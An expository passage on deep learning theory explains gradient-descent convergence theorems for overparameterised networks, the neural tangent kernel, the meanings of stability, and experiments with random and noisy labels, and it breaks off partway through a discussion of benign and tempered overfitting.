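# Does gradient descent in overparameterised neural networks find solutions that generalise, and what do stability analyses show?

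## The question and the notions it rests on

Generalisation is a model's ability to predict well on data not used in its training. The models considered here are neural networks, which are functions built from layers of simple units, with an adjustable number, called a weight, on each connection between units. Training searches for weights that make the network's predictions match a set of examples. The usual method is gradient descent (GD), which repeatedly moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error on those examples fastest.

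A model with far more parameters than training examples can fit the examples by memorising them, and statistics textbooks long treated this as a reason to keep models small. Neural networks are an exception. Wide ResNets, a family of image classifiers, have about a hundred times as many parameters as training examples (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2019, *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*). *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) repeats an experiment by Zhang and co-workers in which networks reach zero training error whether the labels on the images are correct or random. When trained on the correct labels, the same kind of network also predicts well on new images.

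Since 2018, theorems have shown that if a network is wide enough, gradient descent drives the error on the training examples to zero. Whether the weights it finds also predict well on new data is a separate and harder question.

### A small regression problem

In supervised learning, pairs of an input and a label follow an unknown probability distribution. The learner receives $n$ pairs, drawn independently from this distribution, and must produce a function that predicts the label of a new input. When the label is a number, the task is called regression.

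Suppose the input $x$ is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, and the label $y$ is $x$ plus noise, which is $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$ with equal probability. The learner is given only the three examples $(0, \tfrac12)$, $(1, \tfrac12)$ and $(2, \tfrac52)$.

The learner fits them with a two-layer network of width $m$, meaning one with $m$ hidden units:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\Bigl(a_1\,\sigma(\mathbf{w}_1\cdot\mathbf{x})+\dots+a_m\,\sigma(\mathbf{w}_m\cdot\mathbf{x})\Bigr), \qquad \sigma(z)=\max(z,0).$$

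Here $\mathbf{x}=(x,1)$ is the input with a constant 1 appended, and $\sigma$ is the ReLU activation function. Each unit has a weight vector $\mathbf{w}_r$, which starts at a random value and is trained, and an output weight $a_r$, which is randomly set to $+1$ or $-1$ and stays fixed. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) proved one of the early convergence theorems for this network in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*. In the example, each unit contributes a hinge, which is zero on one side of some point and a straight line on the other, so the network's output is a piecewise-linear curve with at most $m$ kinks.

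The error on one example is half the squared difference between prediction and label, $\tfrac12(f(\mathbf{x}_i)-y_i)^2$. The training loss, which statisticians call the empirical risk, is the average of this over the $n$ training examples. One step of GD with step size $\eta$ changes every weight vector at once:

$$\mathbf{w}_r \;\leftarrow\; \mathbf{w}_r - \frac{\eta\,a_r}{n\sqrt m}\sum_{i:\ \mathbf{w}_r\cdot\mathbf{x}_i\ge 0}\bigl(f(\mathbf{x}_i)-y_i\bigr)\,\mathbf{x}_i .$$

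The sum runs only over the examples for which unit $r$ is on. For example, a unit with $a_r=+1$ and $\mathbf{w}_r=(1,-\tfrac12)$ is off at $x=0$ and on at $x=1$ and $x=2$. If the network currently predicts 0 everywhere, the two active examples have errors $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac52$, so the step moves this unit's weights by $\frac{\eta}{3\sqrt m}(5.5,\,3)$. Much of the theory depends on the factor $1/\sqrt m$, which means that any single unit has to move less in a wider network.

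Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) replaces the average gradient over all $n$ examples with the gradient on one example, or on a small batch. To choose the example, SGD commonly either draws one at random at every step or shuffles the training set and cycles through it (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2016, *Train faster, generalize better*). One pass over the data is called an epoch.

### Training loss, test loss and the gap between them

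The test loss, or population risk, is the expected error on a fresh example from the same distribution. The generalisation gap is test loss minus training loss. Excess risk is test loss minus the lowest test loss any predictor could achieve. In the example that minimum is $\tfrac18 = 0.125$, because even a learner who knew the true relation could not predict the coin flips.

The example is small enough to work out exactly for four candidate predictors.

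| Predictor | Training loss | Test loss | Gap | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true relation, $f=x$ | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| Least-squares line, $f=x+\tfrac16$ | 0.111 | 0.139 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| Two-unit network through all three points | 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.042 |
| The same, plus a spike of height 10 at $x=\tfrac12$ | 0 | 4.333 | 4.333 | 4.208 |

The two-unit network is constant at $\tfrac12$ until $x=1$ and then rises with slope 2. It interpolates the data, meaning that it fits every training example exactly, including the noise. Six hidden units, three with each output sign, would be enough to interpolate any three labels on these inputs, and a network with that many units is overparameterised. The spike in the last row uses three extra units and is zero at every training input, so it does not change the training loss.

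Zero training loss therefore does not determine the predictor. The 2020 survey *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* notes that an overparameterised network usually has many global minima (settings of the weights with the lowest possible training loss), and that different training algorithms may pick different ones. If trained networks do not have spikes, something other than the training loss must be the reason, and the obvious candidate is the algorithm.

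The definitions give an identity that organises the whole subject:

$$\text{test loss} = \text{training loss} + \text{generalisation gap}.$$

A convergence theorem bounds the first term on the right but not the gap. The last two rows of the table have the same first term.

Chen, Jin and Yu (2018), in *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms*, use a version of the identity for excess risk. Let $\hat w$ be the weights the algorithm returns and $w^*$ the weights with the lowest test loss. Since $w^*$ does not depend on the sample, its training loss equals its test loss on average. The expected excess risk of $\hat w$ over $w^*$ is then its expected gap plus the expected difference between the training losses of $\hat w$ and $w^*$. The training loss of $w^*$ is at least the minimum training loss, so

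$$\mathbb{E}[\text{excess risk}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\text{gap}] + \mathbb{E}[\text{optimisation error}],$$

where the optimisation error is how far the training loss of $\hat w$ lies above its minimum. (If no setting of the weights matches the best possible predictor, the shortfall adds a further term, the approximation error.)

An interpolating network has zero optimisation error, so the bound is just the gap. With noisy labels this bound is loose, because the gap is the network's whole test loss, which cannot fall below the noise. In the table, the two-unit network has a gap of 0.167 but an excess risk of only 0.042, and the difference is the unavoidable noise of 0.125. The gap of a network that interpolates noisy labels therefore cannot go to zero. One can instead try to prove that the gap is small when the labels carry no noise, that the excess risk is small when they do, or that the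 gap is small for a network whose training ended before it fitted the noise.

### Kernel methods

A kernel method is a linear model on fixed features. A map $\varphi$, chosen before training, turns each input into a list of features, and training adjusts only the coefficients $\theta$ in $f(x)=\theta\cdot\varphi(x)$. The method is named after the kernel $k(x,x')=\varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(x')$, which measures the similarity of two inputs. The fitted predictions depend on the features only through this kernel. Because $f$ is linear in $\theta$, the squared loss is convex and the classical theory of both optimisation and generalisation applies. Random-feature methods are closely related. They draw a network's hidden weights at random, freeze them, and train only the output layer. Training a whole network can also come very close to a kernel method. The network's gradient with respect to $\mathbf{w}_r$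 is $a_r\mathbf{x}/\sqrt m$ when the unit is on and zero when it is off, so if the weights hardly move, few units switch and the gradients act as fixed features. The kernel these gradients define at initialisation is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), and training that stays close to it is the kernel regime. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) describes this limit as training "without feature evolution". Training in which the features change substantially is called feature learning.

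### The question in Du and colleagues' conclusion

In 2019 Du and colleagues proved that GD reaches zero training loss on deep networks, including residual networks, whose layers add to their input instead of replacing it. Three of their four directions for future work concern the theorem's very large width, its restriction to GD as opposed to SGD, and its rate. The paper "does not address the test loss", and the first direction they list is to show that GD also finds solutions of low test loss, which they call an important problem. They add that the existing results, by Daniely, by Li and Liang, by Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang, and by Arora and colleagues, only show GD working "under the same situations as kernel methods and random feature methods". They suggest that "some algorithm-dependent analyses may be useful" for going further.

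An algorithm-dependent analysis bounds the generalisation gap only for the weights that a particular training procedure returns. The older approach bounds it for every setting of the weights, including the spiked ones, so it is unlikely to work for a network that can fit any data. Du and colleagues cite three examples.

Hardt and colleagues proved that SGD has a small generalisation gap if it runs for few enough steps, however many parameters the model has. Mou, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning*, studied a variant of SGD that adds Gaussian noise at every step. They explained that running time might matter for deep learning in particular because SGD needs many more steps to fit random labels than real ones, so a bound that grows with the number of steps could be small for real labels but too large to be useful for random ones. But Chen and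 colleagues proved that, in the worst case, an algorithm that converges faster must be more sensitive to its data.

Simon Du, one of the people who made the suggestion, knew of a problem with it from the start. In his 2019 paper with Arora, he noted that the bounds in these three works become vacuous, no better than the largest value the loss can take, when the number of epochs is large, which it generally must be to reach zero training loss.

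The item runs together three questions that have since gone separate ways.

Gradient descent reaches zero training loss when the network is sufficiently wide and the inputs are non-degenerate. The 2018 and 2019 theorems prove this for any bounded labels.

The question is then whether the gap, or the excess risk when labels are noisy, is small. Near a kernel, the answer is now quite precise. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that deep networks with smooth activations, trained by GD or SGD, attain the best excess-risk rate that any method could guarantee under standard conditions on the target, with a width polynomial in $n$. The proof compares the network with its infinite-width NTK. Much less is known away from kernels, and *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) still describes the picture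 for overparameterised non-convex problems as "much less clear" than for convex ones.

The demanding part of the 2019 item is whether any guarantee covers more than a kernel method would. A theorem can give a sharp answer about the gap and still show only that a network is as good as a method that learns no features. Zhao (2026), in the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, likewise writes that a result in the kernel regime may explain convergence at large width without explaining feature learning. Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, argue that practical networks train in the feature-learning regime. In one of their experiments, the tangent kernel drifted from its starting point by as much as 4.8 times its initial size, and their theory allows for such drift. How much such a theory explains depends heavily on what it has to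 assume about the training run.

### Three meanings of "stability"

The word "stability" has three unrelated technical senses in these papers, and two of them meet in the 2019 paper alone.

- Stability of the kernel matrix: the table of tangent-kernel values between pairs of training inputs, which Du and colleagues call the Gram matrix, stays close to its initial value throughout training.
- Algorithmic stability: replacing one training example barely changes what the algorithm returns, which, as Richards and Kuzborskij (2021), in *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks*, put it, forces the gap to be small.
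- Dynamical stability: GD with step size $\eta$ stays near a minimum only if the loss surface there is flat enough, with a largest curvature of at most $2/\eta$, the threshold behind what Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, and others call the edge of stability.

Du and colleagues use the stability of the Gram matrix to explain why the training loss falls. They also recommend algorithm-dependent analyses, which points to work on algorithmic stability. Neither kind of stability implies the other, and random labels show why a stable kernel matrix is not enough for generalisation. Suppose a fair coin sets each label to $+1$ or $-1$, independent of the input. The convergence theorem still applies, so the kernel matrix barely changes and the training loss goes to zero. But no predictor can have a test loss below $\tfrac12$ on such data, so the gap between test and training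 loss is at least $\tfrac12$, and an algorithm with a gap that large must be sensitive to individual training examples.

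## What the convergence theorems prove

The training loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, and with ReLU units it is not smooth either, so the classical guarantees for gradient descent do not apply. In their 2018 proof for two-layer ReLU networks, Du and colleagues avoid this problem by tracking the network's $n$ predictions on the training inputs instead of its weights. In a wide network, those predictions follow an almost linear rule, which is easy to analyse.

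### The proof for a two-layer network

Let $u_i(k)$ be the prediction on training input $\mathbf{x}_i$ after $k$ steps, and let $\mathbf{u}(k)$ and $\mathbf{y}$ be the vectors of predictions and labels. Du and colleagues sum the errors over the examples instead of averaging them, so the step size $\eta$ in this section equals the earlier one divided by $n$. They assume that every input has length 1, no two inputs are parallel, and no label exceeds some constant $C$ in absolute value. The weight vectors $\mathbf{w}_r$ start as independent standard Gaussian vectors.

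Suppose first that no hidden unit switches on or off for any training input during a step. The output is then linear in the weights over that step, so a prediction changes by the inner product of its gradient with the weight change. The weight change is itself a sum of gradients, one per example, each multiplied by that example's error. Putting the two together gives

$$\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{u}(k+1) = \bigl(\mathbf{I}-\eta\,\mathbf{H}(k)\bigr)\bigl(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{u}(k)\bigr),$$

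where $\mathbf{H}(k)$ is the Gram matrix, whose entries are inner products of output gradients:

$$\mathbf{H}_{ij}(k)=\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_j \times \text{(the fraction of units that are on for both } \mathbf{x}_i \text{ and } \mathbf{x}_j).$$

Some units do switch, and they add a correction that the proof has to keep small.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. If $\mathbf{H}$ never changed, each step would multiply the part of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1-\eta\lambda$. With a small enough $\eta$ and only positive eigenvalues, every part would shrink geometrically, the one with the smallest eigenvalue most slowly. It remains to prove that the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathbf{H}(k)$ stays above some fixed positive number throughout training.

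At the start of training, each entry of $\mathbf{H}(0)$ is a mean over $m$ independent random units, so for large $m$ it is close to its expected value. Du and colleagues prove that the matrix of expected values, $\mathbf{H}^\infty$, has a positive smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_0$ whenever no two inputs are parallel. If the width is of order $(n^2/\lambda_0^2)\log(n/\delta)$, the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathbf{H}(0)$ is then above $\tfrac34\lambda_0$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

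During training, the weights would have to move for $\mathbf{H}$ to change. The length of each step is proportional to the current error. If the error has shrunk geometrically up to now, the step lengths form a geometric series with a finite sum:

$$\|\mathbf{w}_r(k)-\mathbf{w}_r(0)\| \;\le\; \frac{4\sqrt n\,\|\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{u}(0)\|}{\sqrt m\,\lambda_0}.$$

Because of the $\sqrt m$ in the denominator, a unit in a wide network stays close to its starting point. A unit that moves by less than $R$ can switch for input $\mathbf{x}_i$ only if $|\mathbf{w}_r(0)\cdot\mathbf{x}_i|<R$. That inner product is a standard Gaussian, so this condition holds with probability below $0.8R$, and few units can switch. Summing the effect over all $n^2$ entries of $\mathbf{H}(k)$ shows that its smallest eigenvalue stays above $\lambda_0/2$ as long as $R$ is at most a small constant times $\delta\lambda_0/n^2$.

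The argument looks circular, since the error shrinks because the weights stay close and the weights stay close because the error shrinks. Induction over the steps removes the circle, provided that the distance the weights can travel is smaller than the distance $R$ that the Gram matrix tolerates. Setting one below the other and solving for $m$ gives the width condition. The theorem is that if

$$m \;\ge\; \text{const}\cdot\frac{n^6}{\lambda_0^4\,\delta^3}$$

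and $\eta$ is of order $\lambda_0/n^2$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random start, for every $k$,

$$\|\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{u}(k)\|^2 \;\le\; \Bigl(1-\frac{\eta\lambda_0}{2}\Bigr)^{k}\,\|\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{u}(0)\|^2 .$$

A network can fit its data even though no unit moves much. Each of its $m$ units moves a distance of order $1/\sqrt m$ and contributes to the output with a factor $1/\sqrt m$, so coordinated movement of all the units changes the output by order 1.

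### An example with two inputs

Take two inputs of length 1 at an angle of 60°. A Gaussian weight vector is on for a given input with probability $\tfrac12$ and on for both with probability $\tfrac13$. The inner product of the inputs is $\tfrac12$, so

$$\mathbf{H}^\infty=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12 & \tfrac16\\[2pt] \tfrac16 & \tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvectors are $(1,1)$, with eigenvalue $\tfrac23$, and $(1,-1)$, with eigenvalue $\tfrac13$. The component of the label vector along the first depends on the average of the two labels, and the component along the second depends on their difference.

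Let the labels be 2 and 0, which is $(1,1)+(1,-1)$, and let the predictions start at zero. With $\eta=1$, each step multiplies the common part of the error by $\tfrac13$ and the difference part by $\tfrac23$. (The theorem's own step size is far smaller, but this linear rule converges for any $\eta$ below 3.)

| Step | Common part of the error | Difference part of the error | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
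| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1.000, 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.111 | 0.444 | 1.444, 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.132 | 1.864, 0.128 |
| 10 | 0.00002 | 0.017 | 1.983, 0.017 |

The prediction for the second input was correct at the start. The first step makes it wrong, because the two inputs are similar and raising one prediction raises the other. Later steps reduce this error. After five steps, the part of the error common to both predictions has almost gone, while 13% of the difference between their errors remains.

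The gap between the two speeds widens as the inputs get closer. At an angle of 6° the eigenvalues are about 0.98 and 0.019, and shrinking the difference part by a factor of 1,000 takes about 350 steps instead of 17. At 0° the smaller eigenvalue is zero, as it should be, because no function can give one input two labels.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the neural tangent kernel and showed that, in an infinitely wide network, the component of the error with kernel eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ decays as $e^{-\lambda_i t}$ in training time $t$. They took this as a theoretical motivation for early stopping, which means ending training before the training loss reaches its minimum. A run that ends early has fitted the components with large eigenvalues but not most of the others.

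### The neural tangent kernel and the kernel regime

For any network with output $f(x;\theta)$ and weights $\theta$, the tangent kernel at $\theta$ is the inner product of output gradients at two inputs:

$$\Theta_\theta(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta).$$

The Gram matrix is this kernel evaluated on pairs of training inputs. In general the kernel is random at initialisation, because the weights are, and it changes as they are trained. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel at initialisation converges to a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights, and that the kernel stays at this limit during training. The NTK is the kernel at initialisation, and the kernel regime, also known as lazy training, is training in which the kernel stays close to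 the NTK.

In the kernel regime one can replace the network by its first-order expansion around the initial weights $\theta_0$,

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

This is linear in $\theta-\theta_0$, with the initial gradients as fixed features, so apart from the starting function $f(x;\theta_0)$ it is a kernel method.

Jacot and colleagues' theorem covers gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, over a fixed training time. Du and colleagues point out in their 2019 paper that this does not establish convergence to a global minimum. According to *The asymptotic spectrum of the Hessian of DNN throughout training* (2019), Arora and co-workers later extended the result that the kernel stays constant to unlimited training time for the squared loss.

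*A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) bounds the error of the first-order expansion for deep ReLU networks of finite width. If the weights stay within a distance $\omega$ of their initial values, the expansion differs from the true output by at most about $\omega^{4/3}\sqrt m$, ignoring depth and logarithmic factors. In the paper's theorem, gradient descent moves the weights by about $1/\sqrt m$ times a polynomial in $n$. The error therefore falls slowly, roughly as $m^{-1/6}$, but a width polynomial in $n$ and the depth is enough to make it small.

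The constant-kernel result requires the factor $1/\sqrt m$ in front of the sum as well as large width. Practitioners usually drop this factor and make the initial weights smaller instead. Both conventions can represent the same functions, but their gradients differ, and the survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) shows that under the practitioners' convention the kernel at initialisation grows without limit as the width increases.

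### Deeper networks

With several hidden layers, a change in the first layer alters the input of the second, and so on up the network. In 2019 Du and colleagues extended the two-layer argument to this case for smooth activation functions such as softplus, $\log(1+e^z)$, with all layers trained. The recursion for the prediction errors keeps its form, and the Gram matrix becomes a sum of one matrix per layer. None of these matrices has a negative eigenvalue, so it is enough to bound one of them from below, and they choose the matrix of the last hidden layer. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest eigenvalue of its infinite-width limit. For a fully connected network with $L$ hidden layers, gradient descent reaches zero training loss at a geometric rate if the width is at least of order

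$$2^{O(L)}\,\frac{n^4}{\lambda^4},$$

plus terms of lower order in $n$. For $L=1$ this improves the two-layer exponent from 6 to 4, thanks to the smooth activation.

The exponential factor arises because deviations can grow from layer to layer. At finite width the Gram matrix of the first layer deviates slightly from its limit, and each further layer can multiply the deviation by a constant. If that constant were 2, thirty layers would multiply it by about a billion. In the residual network that Du and colleagues study, each layer adds a term scaled by $1/L$ to its input, so it multiplies the deviation by only $1+O(1/L)$. At $1+\tfrac1{30}$ per layer, thirty layers multiply it by about 2.7. The required width is then polynomial in both $n$ and $L$, of order $n^4L^2$ if one ignores factors that depend on the inputs.

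Du and colleagues presented this as a theoretical explanation of why residual connections help. Allen-Zhu and colleagues disagreed. They proved convergence for fully connected ReLU networks with a width polynomial in depth, so residual networks have no exponential advantage. Their proof avoids the exponential factor by bounding the whole product of layer matrices at random initialisation, which grows no faster than $\sqrt L$, instead of multiplying the bounds for single layers. Du and colleagues had noted that a careful initialisation might avoid this factor for activations such as ReLU. The factor $2^{O(L)}$ is best read as a result of one method of proof, not as evidence that deep plain networks need such widths.

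Allen-Zhu and colleagues also cover stochastic gradient descent, other losses and convolutional networks. They replace the condition on the smallest eigenvalue with the easier-to-check condition that any two inputs lie at least a distance $\varphi$ apart. In the same month, Zou, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks*, proved a similar theorem for two-class problems in which only inputs with different labels need to be separated. This helps when data are drawn at random, because the nearest two of $n$ random inputs get closer as $n$ grows, while the gap between two classes may stay the same.

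### How wide is wide enough

These widths are far larger than any in use. Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the required width for deep ReLU networks from order $n^{24}$ to order $n^8$ by proving a better lower bound on the gradient and a tighter bound on the length of the path the weights take. They also showed that $\lambda_0$ is at least of order $\varphi/n^2$, so conditions stated in $\lambda_0$ can be compared with those stated in $\varphi$. The two-layer requirement $n^6/\lambda_0^4$, for example, becomes $n^{14}/\varphi^4$.

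For a training set of 50,000 examples, $n^8$ is about $4\times10^{37}$. In *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks*, Kawaguchi and Huang (2019) compare this number with the roughly 11 million parameters of an 18-layer residual network that reaches 100% training accuracy on data sets of that size. Their theorem requires only on the order of $n$ parameters in total, up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that fewer than $n$ times the number of outputs cannot suffice for every data set.

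The proof sets the step size to zero in every layer except the output layer. The hidden layers keep their random weights, and the remaining problem is convex. If the last hidden layer has about $n$ units, it almost surely gives the $n$ inputs linearly independent features. The theorem therefore covers a random-feature method inside a deep network and cannot explain what training the hidden layers achieves.

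| Result | Network | Width per hidden layer, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, 2018 | two-layer, ReLU | $n^6/\lambda_0^4$ |
| Du and colleagues, 2019 | fully connected, smooth activation | $2^{O(L)}\,n^4/\lambda^4$ |
| Du and colleagues, 2019 | residual, smooth activation | $n^4L^2$, times factors that depend on the inputs |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | fully connected, ReLU | $n^{24}L^{12}/\varphi^8$ |
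| Zou and Gu | fully connected, ReLU | $n^8L^{12}/\varphi^4$ |
| Kawaguchi and Huang | fully connected, smooth activation, only the output layer trained | $n$ in the last hidden layer, less in the others |

Two further results reduce the required network size in narrower settings. According to *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025), Oymak and Soltanolkotabi proved that gradient descent converges geometrically to a nearby global minimum once the square root of the number of parameters exceeds $n$, and Ji and Telgarsky proved that polylogarithmic width is enough for the logistic loss. Ji and Telgarsky's proof relies on a property of two-layer ReLU networks that deep networks lack.

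Work from 2026 mostly tries to prove convergence outside the kernel regime, but with a weaker conclusion or a stronger assumption. *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (2026) gives a convergence rate with no condition on the initialisation, data, depth or width, but only to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero and the loss may still be high. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) requires only one wide block near the output, with more units than the number of examples times the dimension, and allows step sizes that do not shrink with width. It also guarantees only that gradient descent comes near a stationary point, although the paper adds that exact stationary points outside an exceptional set are global minima.

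Another line of work, which does not rely on the kernel regime, studies very wide shallow models whose initial units densely cover the space of possible weights. It shows that if gradient flow on such a model converges, it converges to a global minimum. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) extends this result from ReLU and sigmoid-like activations to GELU and SiLU, which are smooth relatives of ReLU, and to a single attention layer.

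Chatterjee (2026), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, replaces the width condition with the assumption that the inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many input dimensions as examples. Under this assumption, even a network with one hidden unit can fit the data. The proof again bounds the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel from below in a ball around the starting weights, and shows that gradient descent never leaves the ball. The first-layer weights start at zero, the other hidden weights start positive and the output weights start large. The zero weights make the initial output zero however large the output weights are, and the large output weights make the gradient in the first layer large.

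Of these results, those that guarantee zero training loss at a known rate for general inputs all concern networks whose weights stay close to their initial values or whose hidden layers are frozen.

### Where the labels enter

The labels enter the two-layer proof only through the initial error $\|\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{u}(0)\|$, which limits how far the weights can move. The assumption $|y_i|\le C$ keeps this error small. The Gram matrix, its limit $\mathbf{H}^\infty$, the eigenvalue $\lambda_0$, the step size and the guaranteed rate depend only on the inputs. The theorem would therefore still hold, with the same width and rate, if the labels were shuffled among the inputs.

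The theorems for deep networks do not require meaningful labels either. Du and colleagues and Allen-Zhu and colleagues assume only that the labels are bounded, and Chatterjee's theorem allows arbitrary labels, although the required size of the output weights and the permitted step size may depend on them. The theorem of Zou and colleagues requires a positive distance between inputs with different labels, but any labelling meets this condition if all the inputs are distinct. Bad labels therefore raise the required width without invalidating the result.

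Labels affect the actual speed of training. In the example with two inputs, the labels $(1,1)$ lie entirely in the fast direction and the labels $(1,-1)$ entirely in the slow one. The convergence theorem does not capture this difference because its bound applies the slowest component's rate to every component.

In 2018, Du and colleagues tested their two-layer theory on 1,000 inputs drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions. They drew each label from a standard Gaussian distribution, independently of its input. As the theory predicts, wider networks converged faster, fewer of their units switched, and their weights stayed closer to the start. Because the labels are noise, fitting them does not help a network predict the label of a new input, for which the best prediction is always zero.

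## Why zero training loss does not fix the test loss

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on photographs with random labels, an experiment that Arora and colleagues later repeated. Their result is the simplest counterexample to the idea that zero training loss implies low test loss.

### Random labels

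"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" (Zhang et al., 2017) mainly uses CIFAR-10, a data set with 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Zhang et al. replaced every training label with a random class and kept the network, optimiser and step-size schedule the same. A small version of Inception, a convolutional network with 1.65 million weights, still matched every training label, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the 10% expected from guessing. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. Fitting the random labels took longer by only a small constant factor.

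Zhang and colleagues also mixed the two cases by giving each training image a random label with a chosen probability. The network fitted all the training labels at every noise level, while the test error rose steadily with the noise until it reached 90%, the error rate of random guessing. Without any tuning, a larger Inception network matched 95.2% of random training labels even on ImageNet, which has about a million images in 1,000 categories.

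*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this rules out the idea that training only ever uses a simple subset of the functions a network can represent. A simple class of functions has a small generalisation gap whatever the labels are. Random labels force the test error up to chance, so a small gap would force the training error up too, but the training error was zero. Any explanation of good test performance therefore has to involve the relation between labels and inputs.

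Networks that fit the true labels perfectly can still differ widely in test accuracy. The small Inception and a slightly larger fully connected network, with three hidden layers of 512 units, both fitted the true labels of the same CIFAR-10 images perfectly. The fully connected network scored only 52.39% on the test images, 33 points below the small Inception.

### Bad minima that SGD can reach

In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) tested whether a given architecture trained on true labels can reach only minima that generalise well. They made several copies of every training image, blanked out a random subset of the pixels in each copy, and gave each copy its own random label. They trained a network on these copies until it had memorised them, then used the resulting weights as the starting point for training on the original images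 with the true labels. Building this "adversarial" starting point requires only the images, not their true labels.

In the table, an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 reached 100% training accuracy from either starting point with plain SGD, and at least 99.99% in the other rows.

| Training on the true labels | Test accuracy from a random start | Test accuracy from the adversarial start |
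|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| with a penalty on large weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| with momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| with data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| with augmentation and the penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |

From the adversarial start, plain SGD changed the weights by only about 0.2 of their final length, compared with 0.95 from a random start. It made the smallest changes that fitted the true labels. Any one of the three standard additions removed most of the damage. Liu and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation matters more than researchers had thought. They used only standard step sizes and note that unusually large ones might also have moved plain SGD away from the adversarial start.

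Full-batch gradient descent can reach a minimum with mediocre test accuracy even from a random initialisation, which is what people use in practice and what the convergence theorems assume. In *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021), it reached 100% training accuracy but only 76% test accuracy from such a start, well below the minibatch SGD baseline. Minibatch SGD cannot leave a minimum that fits every example, because the gradient of each example is zero there. Adding fresh noise to the labels during training keeps the weights moving. With this noise, SGD improved from the 76% minimum to the baseline, and from a 48% minimum reached from an adversarial initialisation to within one point of the baseline.

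*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training on random labels first can help or hurt later training on fresh images, and attributes the harm to the later layers becoming too specialised. Liu and colleagues instead reused the same images with conflicting labels.

### Noisy labels

Most real datasets fall between true and random labels, since some of their labels are wrong. How much interpolating such data raises the test error varies a great deal. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar et al., 2022) classifies the outcomes by what happens to an interpolating predictor's test error as the number of training examples grows.

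- In benign overfitting, the test loss approaches the lowest value any predictor could reach.
- In tempered overfitting, it settles at a higher but finite level.
- In catastrophic overfitting, it grows without limit or, in classification, reaches chance.

A linear example shows how all three can arise. Let the label be $y=s+\varepsilon$, where the feature $s$ has variance 1 and the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The model also receives $p>n$ irrelevant features, each an independent Gaussian with variance $\lambda$. Gradient descent from zero weights finds the interpolating solution with the smallest weights.

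To fit the $n$ noise values, that solution uses the irrelevant features. If $p$ is much larger than $n$, the smallest weights that do the job have squared length of about $n\sigma^2/(p\lambda)$. On a new input, each irrelevant feature has variance $\lambda$, so these weights add

$$\lambda\cdot\frac{n\sigma^2}{p\lambda}=\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{p}$$

to the expected squared error. The irrelevant features also take over part of the signal, which lowers the weight on $s$ from 1 to about $n/(n+p\lambda)$.

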